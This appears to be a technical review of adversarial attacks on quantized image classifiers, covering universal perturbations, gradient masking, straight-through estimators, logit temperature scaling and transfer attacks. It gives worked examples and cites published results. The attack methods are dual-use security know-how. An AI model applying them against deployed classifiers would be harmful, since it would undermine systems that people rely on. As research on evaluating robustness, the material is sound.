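Before the work on quantized networks, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes.

Their answer is that small changes add up, as they did in the linear classifier. With n weights of average magnitude m, the best δ shifts the score by ε · m · n. In their best-known example they changed GoogLeNet's answer for a photograph by moving each value by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image. (This was a per-input attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient.)

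The same applies to the first layer of a quantized network. A typical unit there looks at a window of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 values. If its weights have an average magnitude of 0.2 and δ matches their signs, a budget of 0.039 shifts the unit's output by 0.039 × 27 × 0.2, or 0.21. Low-bit rounding comes only after this sum, since designers usually leave the first layer at higher precision. A comparison between ε and the gap between levels, as in the case for coarse arithmetic, therefore underestimates what the rounding has to remove. (A UAP can't match every unit at once, so 0.21 is the most that one unit would see.)

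### A 2-bit unit

But suppose the shift is small, say 0.04, and the unit has 2 bits. Its levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and it switches between them at the thresholds 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6.

| Clean value | Rounded | Value after the shift | Rounded | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.24 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.44 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.333 | 0.52 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.64 | 0.667 | 0 |

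At 0.40 the shift vanishes, as the argument for coarse arithmetic predicts. At 0.48 it becomes more than eight times as large.

These two effects can balance. For example, if the unit's clean values on 25 images are spread evenly between the thresholds 1/6 and 1/2, a shift of 0.04 carries the top three over the upper threshold. After rounding, those three each jump by 1/3, for a total change of 1, and the other 22 don't move. Without rounding, all 25 would move by 0.04, which also adds up to 1.

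This holds in general. Let Δ be the gap between levels and s a shift smaller than Δ. If the values are spread evenly over a gap, the share s/Δ lies close enough to the threshold to cross it, and each of these moves by Δ. The average movement is

(s/Δ) · Δ = s.

(If s is larger than Δ, every value moves by at least one whole level and some by one more, and the average is still s.) So for evenly spread values, rounding takes nothing away from the average shift at any bit-width:

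| Bits | Gap | Share of values that move | Distance they move | Average movement | Root-mean-square movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 4% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 12% | 0.333 | 0.04 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 28% | 0.143 | 0.04 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 60% | 0.067 | 0.04 | 0.052 |
| No rounding | – | 100% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.040 |

A UAP has to work across many images, so its average effect matters, and rounding preserves that average. A universal attacker cannot aim at values near a threshold, but some images will always have values there, and the jump on those images is large enough to make up for the others. Rounding does make the effect uneven, so the pattern pushes some images hard and others not at all. This unevenness partly averages out even within a single image, because a unit in the next layer adds up many rounded values, some of which have jumped.

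Pixel colours give a rough check of whether rounding removes a perturbation. At 5 bits, they have 32 levels about 8.2 apart on the 0–255 scale, so a shift of 8 should still move about 97% of evenly spread colours by a whole level. When Lin and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 images to 5-bit colours and smoothed them slightly, a one-step per-input attack with ε = 8 left 35% of the images correctly classified, compared with 39% without this treatment.

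### Where real activations differ

Activations are not spread evenly. Most layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and many of the remaining values are small. Lin and colleagues use ReLU6, which also caps values at 6. With 3 bits, its levels are 0.857 apart and the first threshold is at 0.43. If a unit's values on most images lie between 0 and 0.3, rounding removes a shift of 0.04 on all of these images, and the average shift is lost too. If the values cluster just below 0.43, rounding makes the average shift larger. The cap at 6 also removes shifts, but it does so in a full-precision ReLU6 network too.

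The spacing of the levels also matters. When it is uneven, as in the work of Matachana and colleagues, rounding preserves the average shift exactly only if the values are spread evenly over the whole range, because values between two close levels move too little and values between two distant levels move too much.

Removing one bit also doesn't always widen the gaps by the same factor. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) compares two common rules for choosing the gap. If the gap is based on the largest value, each bit removed about doubles the rounding error. If it is based on the average magnitude, as in many trained quantizers, the error grows only by a factor of about 1.4, but more of the large values are clipped.

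### Rounding the weights

Rounding the weights leaves the perturbation alone and changes the classifier instead. The one with weights (1, −2, 0.5) can serve as a second illustration. XNOR-Net, a binarization method that Bernhard and colleagues describe, replaces every weight by +α or −α and chooses α to stay as close as possible to the original weights. The best α is their mean absolute value, here 3.5/3 or about 1.17, which gives

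w = (1, −2, 0.5) → (1.17, −1.17, 1.17).

At ε = 0.1, the best pattern for turning A into B, (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), lowered every score by 0.35. Binarization keeps the signs of the weights and the sum of their absolute values, 3.5, so the best δ is unchanged and still lowers every score by 0.35. Both m and n in the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues stay the same after binarization.

The clean scores do change. Here are three inputs of class A, on a scale where zero is a medium grey:

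| Input | Original weights, before → after | Binarized weights, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.10 → −0.25 (wrong) | 0.47 → 0.12 (right) |
| (0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.50 → 0.15 (right) | 0.23 → −0.12 (wrong) |
| (0.1, −0.1, −0.3) | 0.15 → −0.20 (wrong) | −0.12 → −0.47 (wrong from the start) |

After binarization, the network classifies the first input correctly despite the perturbation, but the perturbation makes it misclassify the second. It misclassifies the third even without an attack. Whether the error rate rises or falls depends on how many inputs of each kind there are, which the number of bits does not determine. A network trained with binary weights would also have different signs, which this example ignores.

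Other schemes don't keep the sum exactly. If a ternary network sets the smallest weight to zero and the others to ±1.5, the same δ lowers the score by 0.30 instead of 0.35. The gain is small, and the clean scores shift again.

For a linear classifier with two classes, even a per-input attack needs only two patterns, one for each class. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked such a classifier, which was trained to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart. Their pattern used only the signs of the classifier's weights, in effect a 1-bit copy of them. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

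### Error amplification

A network has many layers, and what matters is how large the perturbation has become by the time it reaches each rounding step. Lin and colleagues measured this with a normalized distance between the activations A of a clean image and those of its attacked version:

D = ‖A − A_adv‖₂ / ‖A‖₂.

In one experiment, 128 CIFAR-10 images were attacked separately with perturbation budgets from 1 to 8. The distance between the clean and attacked activations was measured at the first layer of a Wide ResNet, before and after rounding the activations to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the distance for budgets up to about 3 and increased it for larger budgets.

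If the activations in this layer were spread evenly, rounding would increase the Euclidean (root-mean-square) size of small shifts as well as large ones, and the small ones by a greater proportion. So they were probably not spread evenly. If many were weak and lay well below the first threshold, rounding would remove small shifts, while larger ones would move whole groups of values across it.

In a second network, VGG-16, Lin and colleagues followed the distance through all the convolutional layers. It grew from layer to layer, and it grew more when the network had fewer bits. By their account, rounding can remove a perturbation of ±8 out of 255 at the input, but a few layers later the perturbation is too large to remove, and each rounding step from then on adds to it. They call this error amplification.

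The accuracy figures fit. This is the Wide ResNet with ordinary activation quantization, under a one-step per-input attack with ε = 8:

| Bits | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% |

The 5-bit row is the most informative because the network matches the full-precision one on clean images but is about 9 points worse under attack. For VGG-16 at 5 bits, the loss was 25.3 points. The 1-bit row provides little evidence about amplification, since that network hardly works even without an attack.

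Gradient masking can't explain these losses, because it makes a network look safer than it is, and these networks look worse. Perturbations computed on a separately trained VGG-16 gave the same trend. Amplification is less certain to be the cause. A larger D does not necessarily produce more errors, because part of it is scatter that later layers average out. In the table for the shift of 0.04, rounding to 2 bits almost triples the root-mean-square movement but leaves the average unchanged. The better evidence for amplification is that the gap between quantized and full-precision networks disappeared when Lin and colleagues trained the networks to limit it.

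The usual bound on a perturbation's growth uses the Lipschitz constant of each layer, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. These factors multiply, so sixteen layers with a constant of 1.2 could stretch a perturbation up to 18 times. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) applies the same reasoning to the rounding error of the weights, which enters at every layer even without an attack. This bound is a worst case, and actual growth can be far slower. Tarawneh added random noise to all the weights and activations of trained networks and found that in plain networks its effect on the output grows roughly with the square root of the depth, so four times as many layers double it. In residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to a running signal, the growth stopped once the corrections were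 scaled down to suit the depth. An attacker chooses directions that the network stretches more than random ones, so these figures are too low for an attack. They still suggest that amplification depends on the architecture as well as the number of bits.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on small devices, goes further than Lin and colleagues and describes the perturbation as reinforcing the rounding error at each layer. Lin and colleagues' first-layer measurement doesn't support such a one-sided claim, because rounding shrank the smaller perturbations there.

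### Help or harm, depending on strength

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, also found a turning point, but in the opposite direction. They trained small networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on MNIST, rounded only the weights, to between 1 and 10 bits, and attacked each image separately with FGSM at strengths from 0 to 0.5. More bits gave higher accuracy against very weak attacks, but against stronger ones accuracy was higher with fewer bits, and networks with 1-bit weights were the most accurate.

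They call the strength in between the critical attack strength, where the number of bits makes hardly any difference. On MNIST it was 0.01, or about 2.6 colour steps, but this is approximate because they tested strengths 0.005 apart. The turning point in Lin and colleagues' first layer was about 3 steps, but there rounding helped below it and did harm above it.

The two results don't contradict each other, because Lin and colleagues rounded activations while Gorsline and colleagues rounded weights. Gorsline and colleagues explain their result by how close images lie to the network's decision boundaries, not by rounding removing the perturbation. With precise weights, the boundaries can fit tightly around the training images, which helps on clean images but leaves many of them close to a boundary. Coarse weights leave more room between the images and the boundaries.

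They also derive a formula for that room. If boundaries cut the input space into equal simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and the images are spread evenly inside them, the average distance to the nearest boundary is about

1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2)),

for q-bit weights and n inputs. Each additional bit halves it. For MNIST with 1-bit weights this comes to 0.000016, while the critical strength of 0.01 corresponds to a Euclidean length of 0.28. The formula describes a worst case in which the network uses all its precision to draw boundaries as tightly as possible, and trained networks come nowhere near that. It supports the direction of the effect at most.

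Gorsline and colleagues also tested a toy problem in which a network with two inputs has to tell two interleaved spirals apart. The critical strength was 0.125, which they call smaller than on MNIST. The Euclidean length is smaller (0.18 against 0.28), but the change to each input is more than twelve times as large. Networks with few bits did little better than chance on the spirals even without an attack, so the critical strength may simply be the strength at which the attack reduces the more precise networks to similar accuracy.

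Very strong attacks on the spirals became less effective again because FGSM always takes a full-size step, which carried points past the other spiral and into a region of their own class. An attack with the same limit but a smaller step could have stopped in the other spiral's region. The MNIST results may have a similar weakness. Gorsline and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason why 1-bit networks with ReLU units performed best, but they ran no attack that would have tested this.

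## How can an attacker find a direction when rounding hides the gradient?

An attacker using gradients needs to know, for each input value, whether raising it would raise the loss. In a quantized network, two separate problems can hide this information. Rounded activations make the true slope zero almost everywhere. And if the network gives nearly 100% probability to its answers, the loss barely changes with the input, whether or not the activations are rounded. The attacker can use the straight-through estimator to get around the rounding, and can shrink the network's outputs before computing the loss to counter the extreme probabilities. The experiments on both remedies used per-input attacks, so how well they work for UAPs can only be inferred.

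### The staircase and its substitute

The attacker's gradient is a product of slopes, like the gradient of a weight during training, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. If a whole layer rounds its activations, every path from the input to the loss includes a zero slope, so the gradient is zero for all 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call such gradients "shattered". They generalise the straight-through estimator by letting any smooth approximation replace the operation that shatters the gradient in the backward pass. The real operation has to stay in the forward pass. When they used the approximation in both passes against other defences, the attack was many times weaker or failed completely. Even with the real operation in the forward pass, the approximation makes each step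 slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps.

The substitute gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score 2·Q(a) − 3·Q(b), where Q rounds its input to 0 or 1. Suppose also that changing one pixel moves a and b by the same amount.

| | a | b | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | 0.55 → 1 | 0.20 → 0 | 2 |
| Pixel raised by 0.1 | 0.65 → 1 | 0.30 → 0 | 2 |
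| Pixel lowered by 0.1 | 0.45 → 0 | 0.10 → 0 | 0 |

The estimator gives a slope of 2 − 3 = −1, so the attacker raises the pixel and achieves nothing. Lowering it would have brought the score from 2 to 0. The estimator ignores how far each value is from its threshold, so b outweighs a even though b is too far away to matter.

In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) compared a small network with 1-bit weights and activations to its smooth substitute. As they varied a single input, the two outputs followed quite different curves, so they searched for perturbations without a gradient. Each activation is either on or off, so an integer-programming solver can in principle find the best perturbation. On MNIST with ε = 0.01, this took 27 seconds on average for a network with two layers of 100 units, and 777 seconds with 200 units per layer.

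Their faster method, IProp, works backwards from the last hidden layer. It picks activations there that favour the target class, looks for activations one layer earlier that would produce them, and repeats this step down to the pixels. IProp fooled nearly all of their networks more often than a many-step gradient attack did, so the gradient attack was missing errors that were possible within the allowed perturbation.

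The mismatch between rounding and its substitute is most harmful at very low bit-widths, according to *StableQAT* (2026), which deals with training rather than attacks. A universal attack may suffer less from it than a per-input attack. In the example, the values of a and b differ from image to image. If both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising the pixel by 0.1 switches a on in 10% of images and b in another 10% or the same ones. The average change in the score is 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1, exactly as the estimator predicts. So the estimator can be wrong about a single image and right about the average, which is what a UAP has to change. (Real activations are less evenly spread, and errors compound over many rounded layers, so the match won't be exact in practice.)

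### When the output saturates

Gradient attacks also fail on some networks that round only their weights, so rounded activations can't be the only problem. These networks don't round the signal between the pixels and the output, so the attacker can compute the true gradient. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) attacked a ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights using PGD, which takes many small steps along the sign of the gradient from a random starting point and stays within the budget. At ε = 8/255, the network still classified 26.98% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the same attack reduced the full-precision version to 0%.

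Their explanation starts from the network's last layer, which produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits a into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ). The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is then a product:

gradient = (p − y) · J.

The Jacobian J holds the slope of every logit with respect to every input value, or 10 × 3,072 slopes for CIFAR-10. The vector y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class, and p − y is the error signal. If the network gives the true class a probability of almost 1, p nearly equals y, so the error signal is close to zero however steep the slopes in J are.

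If the true class has logit 20 and the only other class has logit 0, the true class's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1, and this gap is the size of the error signal. If the attacker multiplies both logits by 0.1, they become 2 and 0, which raises the error signal to 0.12 without changing the predicted class. This temperature scaling never changes which logit is largest, so any image that fools the scaled network also fools the original.

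The factor, here called t, also multiplies J, so a factor close to zero wipes out the gradient again:

| t | Gap between logits | Error signal | t × error signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with two classes and exact arithmetic the gradient's size wouldn't matter. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ to exactly 1. The true class then drops out of the error signal, and the attack is directed only at raising the other logit, not at lowering the true one. If the gap between the logits exceeds about 100, the other class's probability becomes zero too, and no gradient is left.

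Gupta and Ajanthan's measurements fit this account for the network with 1-bit weights. The signs of the gradient form a vector of 3,072 entries, which has a length of about 55 if no entry is zero. The average length was about 55 for their full-precision ResNet-18 but only 43.9 for the 1-bit-weight version, so on many images some or all of the gradient was exactly zero. Scaling the logits brought the average back to 55.

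The average error signal hardly differed between the two networks (0.009 at full precision and 0.006 with 1-bit weights), but the Jacobian's singular values averaged 8.1 at full precision and 35.3 with 1-bit weights. These values are the factors by which the Jacobian stretches changes in different directions. Steeper logits probably lead to more images with very large gaps, which an average error signal doesn't reveal.

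### Choosing the factor

Gupta and Ajanthan propose two ways of choosing t. Network Jacobian scaling sets t to 1 divided by the average singular value of J, which they estimate from 100 images. After scaling, J neither magnifies nor shrinks a signal on average. For the ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights, t is about 1/35, or 0.028. The attacker also has to keep the probability of the true class at least ρ = 0.01 below 1. A factor guarantees this if

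t < ln((d − 1)(1 − ρ) / ρ) / γ,

where d is the number of classes and γ is the gap between the largest and smallest logits. In the example with two logits, the limit is ln(99)/20, or 0.23.

Hessian norm scaling has no ρ to set. For each image, the attacker tries 100 values of t and keeps the one that gives the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how much the gradient changes when the image changes slightly. For two classes and a network with ReLU units, this norm is proportional to t² · p(1 − p), which for a gap of 20 is largest at t ≈ 0.12. A one-step attack took 0.093 seconds per image with this method, compared with 0.016 with Jacobian scaling and 0.015 with no scaling.

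Here is what scaling did to PGD on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255 with 20 steps:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD, 20 random starts | PGD, Jacobian scaling | PGD, Hessian scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, 1-bit weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
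| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, 1-bit weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The fully binary VGG-16 would have looked like one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks ever built, but its robustness disappeared when the attacker multiplied its ten logits by a constant. Changing the step size instead never brought accuracy under ordinary PGD to zero on the binary ResNet-18 networks. When a gradient entry is zero, PGD has no direction in which to move that input value, whatever the step size.

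As a control, Gupta and Ajanthan kept PGD but replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between logits, which does not saturate in the same way. Accuracy on the ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights fell from 26.98% to 0%, which strongly suggests that saturation was the only problem there. When the activations were also 1-bit, accuracy fell only from 8.57% to 4.57%.

They also compared their scaled gradient attack with IProp on a fully binary MNIST network with five layers of 100 units. Their attack fooled the network more often at every budget shown, even though it used a substitute for the missing gradients. Errors in the substitute therefore seem to weaken a well-tuned attack less than Khalil and colleagues' comparison suggests.

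The scaling factor has to suit the network. PGD left 41.34% accuracy on a ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights that had undergone adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training set. A fixed factor of 0.1 made the attack weaker (54.22%), while the two calculated factors made it slightly stronger (40.76% and 40.67%). This network's robustness appears to be real, or at least scaling does not overcome it.

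Networks with only 1-bit weights are hard to train on ImageNet, so most designs keep the first and last layers in floating point and multiply the other layers by scale factors. Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking in such networks, and ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. Many practical quantized networks resemble these more than they resemble the fully binary VGG-16. Matachana and colleagues, for instance, keep the first and last layers of their networks at 8 bits. However, Gupta and Ajanthan experimented only at 1 bit. They expect scaling to help in the same way at higher bit-widths but do not show it.

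### Telling masking from robustness

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. They list warning signs that Carlini and colleagues later included in a checklist for anyone who tests a defence. The main ones are:

| Check | What to expect without masking | Warning sign |
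| --- | --- | --- |
| More steps | Many steps do better than one | One step does better than many, or extra steps don't help although other attacks still find errors |
| Larger budget | Success rises to 100% | Success levels off below 100% |
| Gradient-free attack | Less successful than the gradient attack | More successful |
| Transfer attack | Less successful than the white-box attack | More successful |

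Carlini and colleagues add that doubling the number of steps at the end should change nothing. If it does, the attack was not finished.

A masked network can pass some of these checks, so a single failure is enough to cast doubt on a robustness figure. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary ResNet-18 networks behaved normally as the perturbation budget grew, but extra steps did not make the attack succeed, and perturbations made on a full-precision network worked better than white-box ones.

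Bernhard and colleagues tried five attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks. Here is the accuracy that remained:

| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights only | 1-bit, both | 2-bit, both | 4-bit, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% | 18% |
| BIM (many gradient steps) | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner (gradient, based on logits) | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
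| SPSA (gradient-free) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO (gradient-free) | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |

("Both" means weights and activations.)

The 1-bit network fails two checks. BIM, which takes many gradient steps, does no more damage than FGSM, which takes one, and SPSA does far more damage than either with the same budget of 0.03. Anyone who ran only FGSM and BIM would have reported an adversarial accuracy of 66%.

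ZOO, a gradient-free attack, leaves the 2-bit network with 83% accuracy, while the gradient-based BIM brings it down to 6%. ZOO estimates each slope by moving one input value a tiny distance h in both directions and dividing the difference in output by 2h. Because rounding makes the output change in steps, the difference is usually zero. When a 2-bit unit crosses a threshold, it jumps by 0.333, which with h = 0.0001 gives an estimated slope of 1,667. SPSA moves all the input values at once in random directions, and Bernhard and colleagues suggest that this makes its estimates better suited to a jagged surface. The failure of a gradient-free attack is therefore weak evidence that a quantized network is robust, especially if the attack relies on tiny differences.

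Bernhard and colleagues attribute the masking to the rounding of activations, since networks with only rounded weights don't show it. This explanation is convincing for ZOO, but for BIM on the 1-bit network, saturation seems at least as likely. The Carlini-Wagner attack gets its gradients from the same straight-through estimator but uses differences between logits instead of cross-entropy, and it still brings accuracy down to 11%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this attack has no fixed L-infinity budget, and the largest change to any value in its successful perturbations averaged 0.08. However, SPSA also uses logits and keeps every change within 0.03.

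The two studies' results also differ for networks with 1-bit weights and full-precision activations, where many-step attacks left 7% accuracy in one study and 26.98% in the other. Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers unquantized, while Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer. That would explain the gap, and it is consistent with the ImageNet result.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how a transfer attack can expose masking. They rebuilt an earlier defence that passes activations through tanh, a function that flattens out towards −1 and 1, and then rounds them to 2 bits. They trained three versions of ResNet-18 on PGD-attacked images and tested each with PGD, first white-box and then with perturbations made on a separately trained VGG-16:

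| Network | Clean | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

Compared with full precision, the tanh network gains 20 points under the white-box attack but loses 4 under the transfer attack. An attacker who doesn't know the network's weights does better than one who knows them all, which makes sense only if the gradient is misleading. The ReLU6 network has the same number of bits and shows no such reversal, so Lin and colleagues attribute the masking mainly to tanh. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so two such units in a row reduce the gradient to about a ten-thousandth of its size. Temperature scaling can't directly repair this saturation inside the network, because t multiplies every slope in J by the same number.

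### Recent attacks on 8-bit networks

At 8 bits, an attacker who has the weights seems to have little trouble finding a direction. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) attacked networks that recognize imagined movements from brain signals (EEG) and explicitly checked for gradient masking. White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of a network quantized to 8 bits after training to 22.57%, and perturbations made on the full-precision version reduced it to 22.78%. For a network with quantization-aware training, the figures were 22.52% and 22.70%. The gradients of the full-precision and 8-bit networks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means identical directions). In a pilot run, attacks with 10, 20 and 50 steps all resulted in the same accuracy.

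The researchers attacked a differentiable simulation of the 8-bit arithmetic. To check the simulation, they also used a small Nvidia computer to run the networks they had quantized after training. The computer's predictions matched the simulation's in 95% to 98% of cases.

An attacker who can only send inputs to an 8-bit device has a harder time. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests by Costa and Pinto in which ZOO reduced a full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 88.3% to 24.7% but left the 8-bit version unchanged at 87.5%. The Square Attack, a random search, reduced the full-precision network's accuracy to 6.1% but the 8-bit version's only to 82.3%. A possible reason is that an 8-bit network can round its output probabilities too. If the network is confident, it may return the same probabilities for an image and a slightly altered copy,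 so the attacker can't tell whether either attack is making progress.

Huckelberry and colleagues avoid the problem by training a copy. They label 50,000 images with the 8-bit network's predicted classes, train an ordinary full-precision network on those labels, and compute PGD perturbations on the copy. At ε = 8/255, these perturbations reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, although the copy agreed with it on only about five images in six. The full-precision version of the same network fell almost as far, from 84.8% to 40.2%, which is evidence against their conclusion that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware. It seems more likely that both versions have the same ordinary weakness and that ZOO could not find it in the 8-bit one.

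Researchers who propose quantization as a defence now tend to expect these objections. *QCLR* (2026), which adds quantization to a system that recognizes human actions from skeleton motion, tests it with PGD, with an attack whose loss uses differences between logits, and with a gradient-free attack. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* recommends getting past masking with transfer attacks, gradient-free search, and averaging the gradient over random transformations of the input. Athalye and colleagues use averaging against defences that behave randomly, but on its own it doesn't help against ordinary rounding, because the gradients being averaged are all zero.

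### From one image to a batch

The batch gradient method for UAPs sums the gradients of many images, and saturation affects this sum differently from a single gradient. Suppose a two-class batch has 95 images with a logit gap of 20 and five with a gap of 2, and the Jacobians are of similar size. The five uncertain images contribute 0.12 each, or 0.6 in total, while the other 95 together contribute 0.0000002. The sign step still has its full length, but its direction comes from the five uncertain images.

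A per-input attack on any of the 95 confident images might make no progress. The UAP still changes, and because different images share weak directions, it may also push some of the confident images towards an error. Saturation therefore probably hinders a universal attack less, but the resulting pattern fits a few images too closely. With t = 0.1, the 95 confident images supply about 83% of the total.

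Jacobian scaling uses one factor for the whole network, so it needs no change for a UAP. Hessian scaling could give each image its own factor, but those factors would also determine how much each image counts in the sum. With either method, the attacker has to lower Shafahi and colleagues' cap on the loss. A cap of 9 takes effect when the wrong logit leads by about 9. Scaling by 0.1 reduces that lead to 0.9 and the loss to 1.24, so a cap left at 9 would take effect far too late.

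The straight-through estimator needs no change either, because the attacker applies it to each image before adding up the gradients. SPSA can estimate the slope of the batch loss instead of one image's loss, but each estimate then requires running the whole batch at least twice. The genetic algorithm of Wang and colleagues doesn't need slopes because it counts errors directly.

Most of the checks carry over to UAPs, but the success rate to expect with an unlimited budget is different. A per-input attack with that budget should succeed on every image. A UAP that may change each value by the full range from black to white can turn every image into the same picture, and the network then always gives the same answer. With ten equally common classes, that answer is wrong for 90% of images, so a universal attack that can't reach a 90% evasion rate with this budget isn't working properly.

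UAPs can also be used to check per-input attacks. The best possible per-input attack lowers accuracy at least as much as a UAP with the same budget, so if a UAP leaves a quantized network with lower accuracy than PGD does, PGD has failed to find some successful perturbations within the budget.

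## Do 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks resist universal perturbations?

Matachana and colleagues ran the first direct test in December 2020, attacking 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks with UAPs. On CIFAR-10, these networks looked more robust than a full-precision one when the attacker computed the UAP on the quantized network itself. But UAPs computed on full-precision networks did more damage to the same quantized networks, so the apparent robustness was mostly due to a weak attack.

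### The networks and their quantizer

Matachana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers in ten classes, one per digit. Images in both datasets are in colour and measure 32 × 32 pixels. For each dataset, they also trained versions with 2-, 3- and 4-bit weights and activations in the hidden layers. For comparison, they pruned (removed parts of) the full-precision network. In one pruned version, PP2, they removed the 30% least active units from the second block of layers.

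The quantizer comes from Li, Dong and Wang (2019), in *Additive Powers-of-Two Quantization*. Powers of two, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, are denser near zero, and a chip can multiply by them efficiently by shifting binary digits. However, adding bits never creates a level between 1/2 and 1, so Li and colleagues build each level as a sum of powers of two.

At 3 bits, for example, an activation level is 0, 1/16, 1/4 or 1/2, plus either 0 or 1/8. The largest sum is 5/8, so multiplying by 1.6 stretches the scale to 1:

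| Bits | Activation levels |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0.021, 0.042, 0.063, 0.083, 0.125, 0.167, 0.188, 0.25, 0.333, 0.375, 0.5, 0.667, 0.688, 0.75, 1 |

The network learns a clipping threshold during training, multiplies these levels by it, and clips larger values to it. Weights need one bit for their sign, so a 2-bit weight can only be zero, the threshold, or minus the threshold.

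The denser spacing lowers the first threshold, below which rounding removes small shifts. At 2 bits, a value must exceed 0.125 to avoid being rounded to zero, compared with 0.167 with evenly spaced levels. At 3 bits, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.071. So this quantizer should remove somewhat fewer small perturbations than a uniform one with the same number of bits. Matachana and colleagues chose it for its accuracy and because it needs 22% less computation than uniform quantization.

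Here are the clean accuracies, with the universal evasion rate that each network starts from:

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Starting evasion rate | SVHN accuracy | Starting evasion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 94.02% | 5.98% | 97.26% | 2.74% |
| 4-bit | 92.20% | 7.80% | 94.99% | 5.01% |
| 3-bit | 92.57% | 7.43% | 95.31% | 4.69% |
| 2-bit | 90.47% | 9.53% | 95.46% | 4.54% |
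| PP2 (pruned) | 91.65% | 8.35% | 93.67% | 6.33% |

On SVHN the 2-bit network is slightly more accurate than the 4-bit one. The difference is half a point and probably due to chance.

### A gain on CIFAR-10, and its reversal

Matachana and colleagues computed white-box UAPs with budgets from ε = 2 to ε = 12. At larger ε, the quantized CIFAR-10 networks had lower evasion rates than the full-precision network. At ε = 10, UAPs computed on each of the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks made that network misclassify about 54% to 63% of the images.

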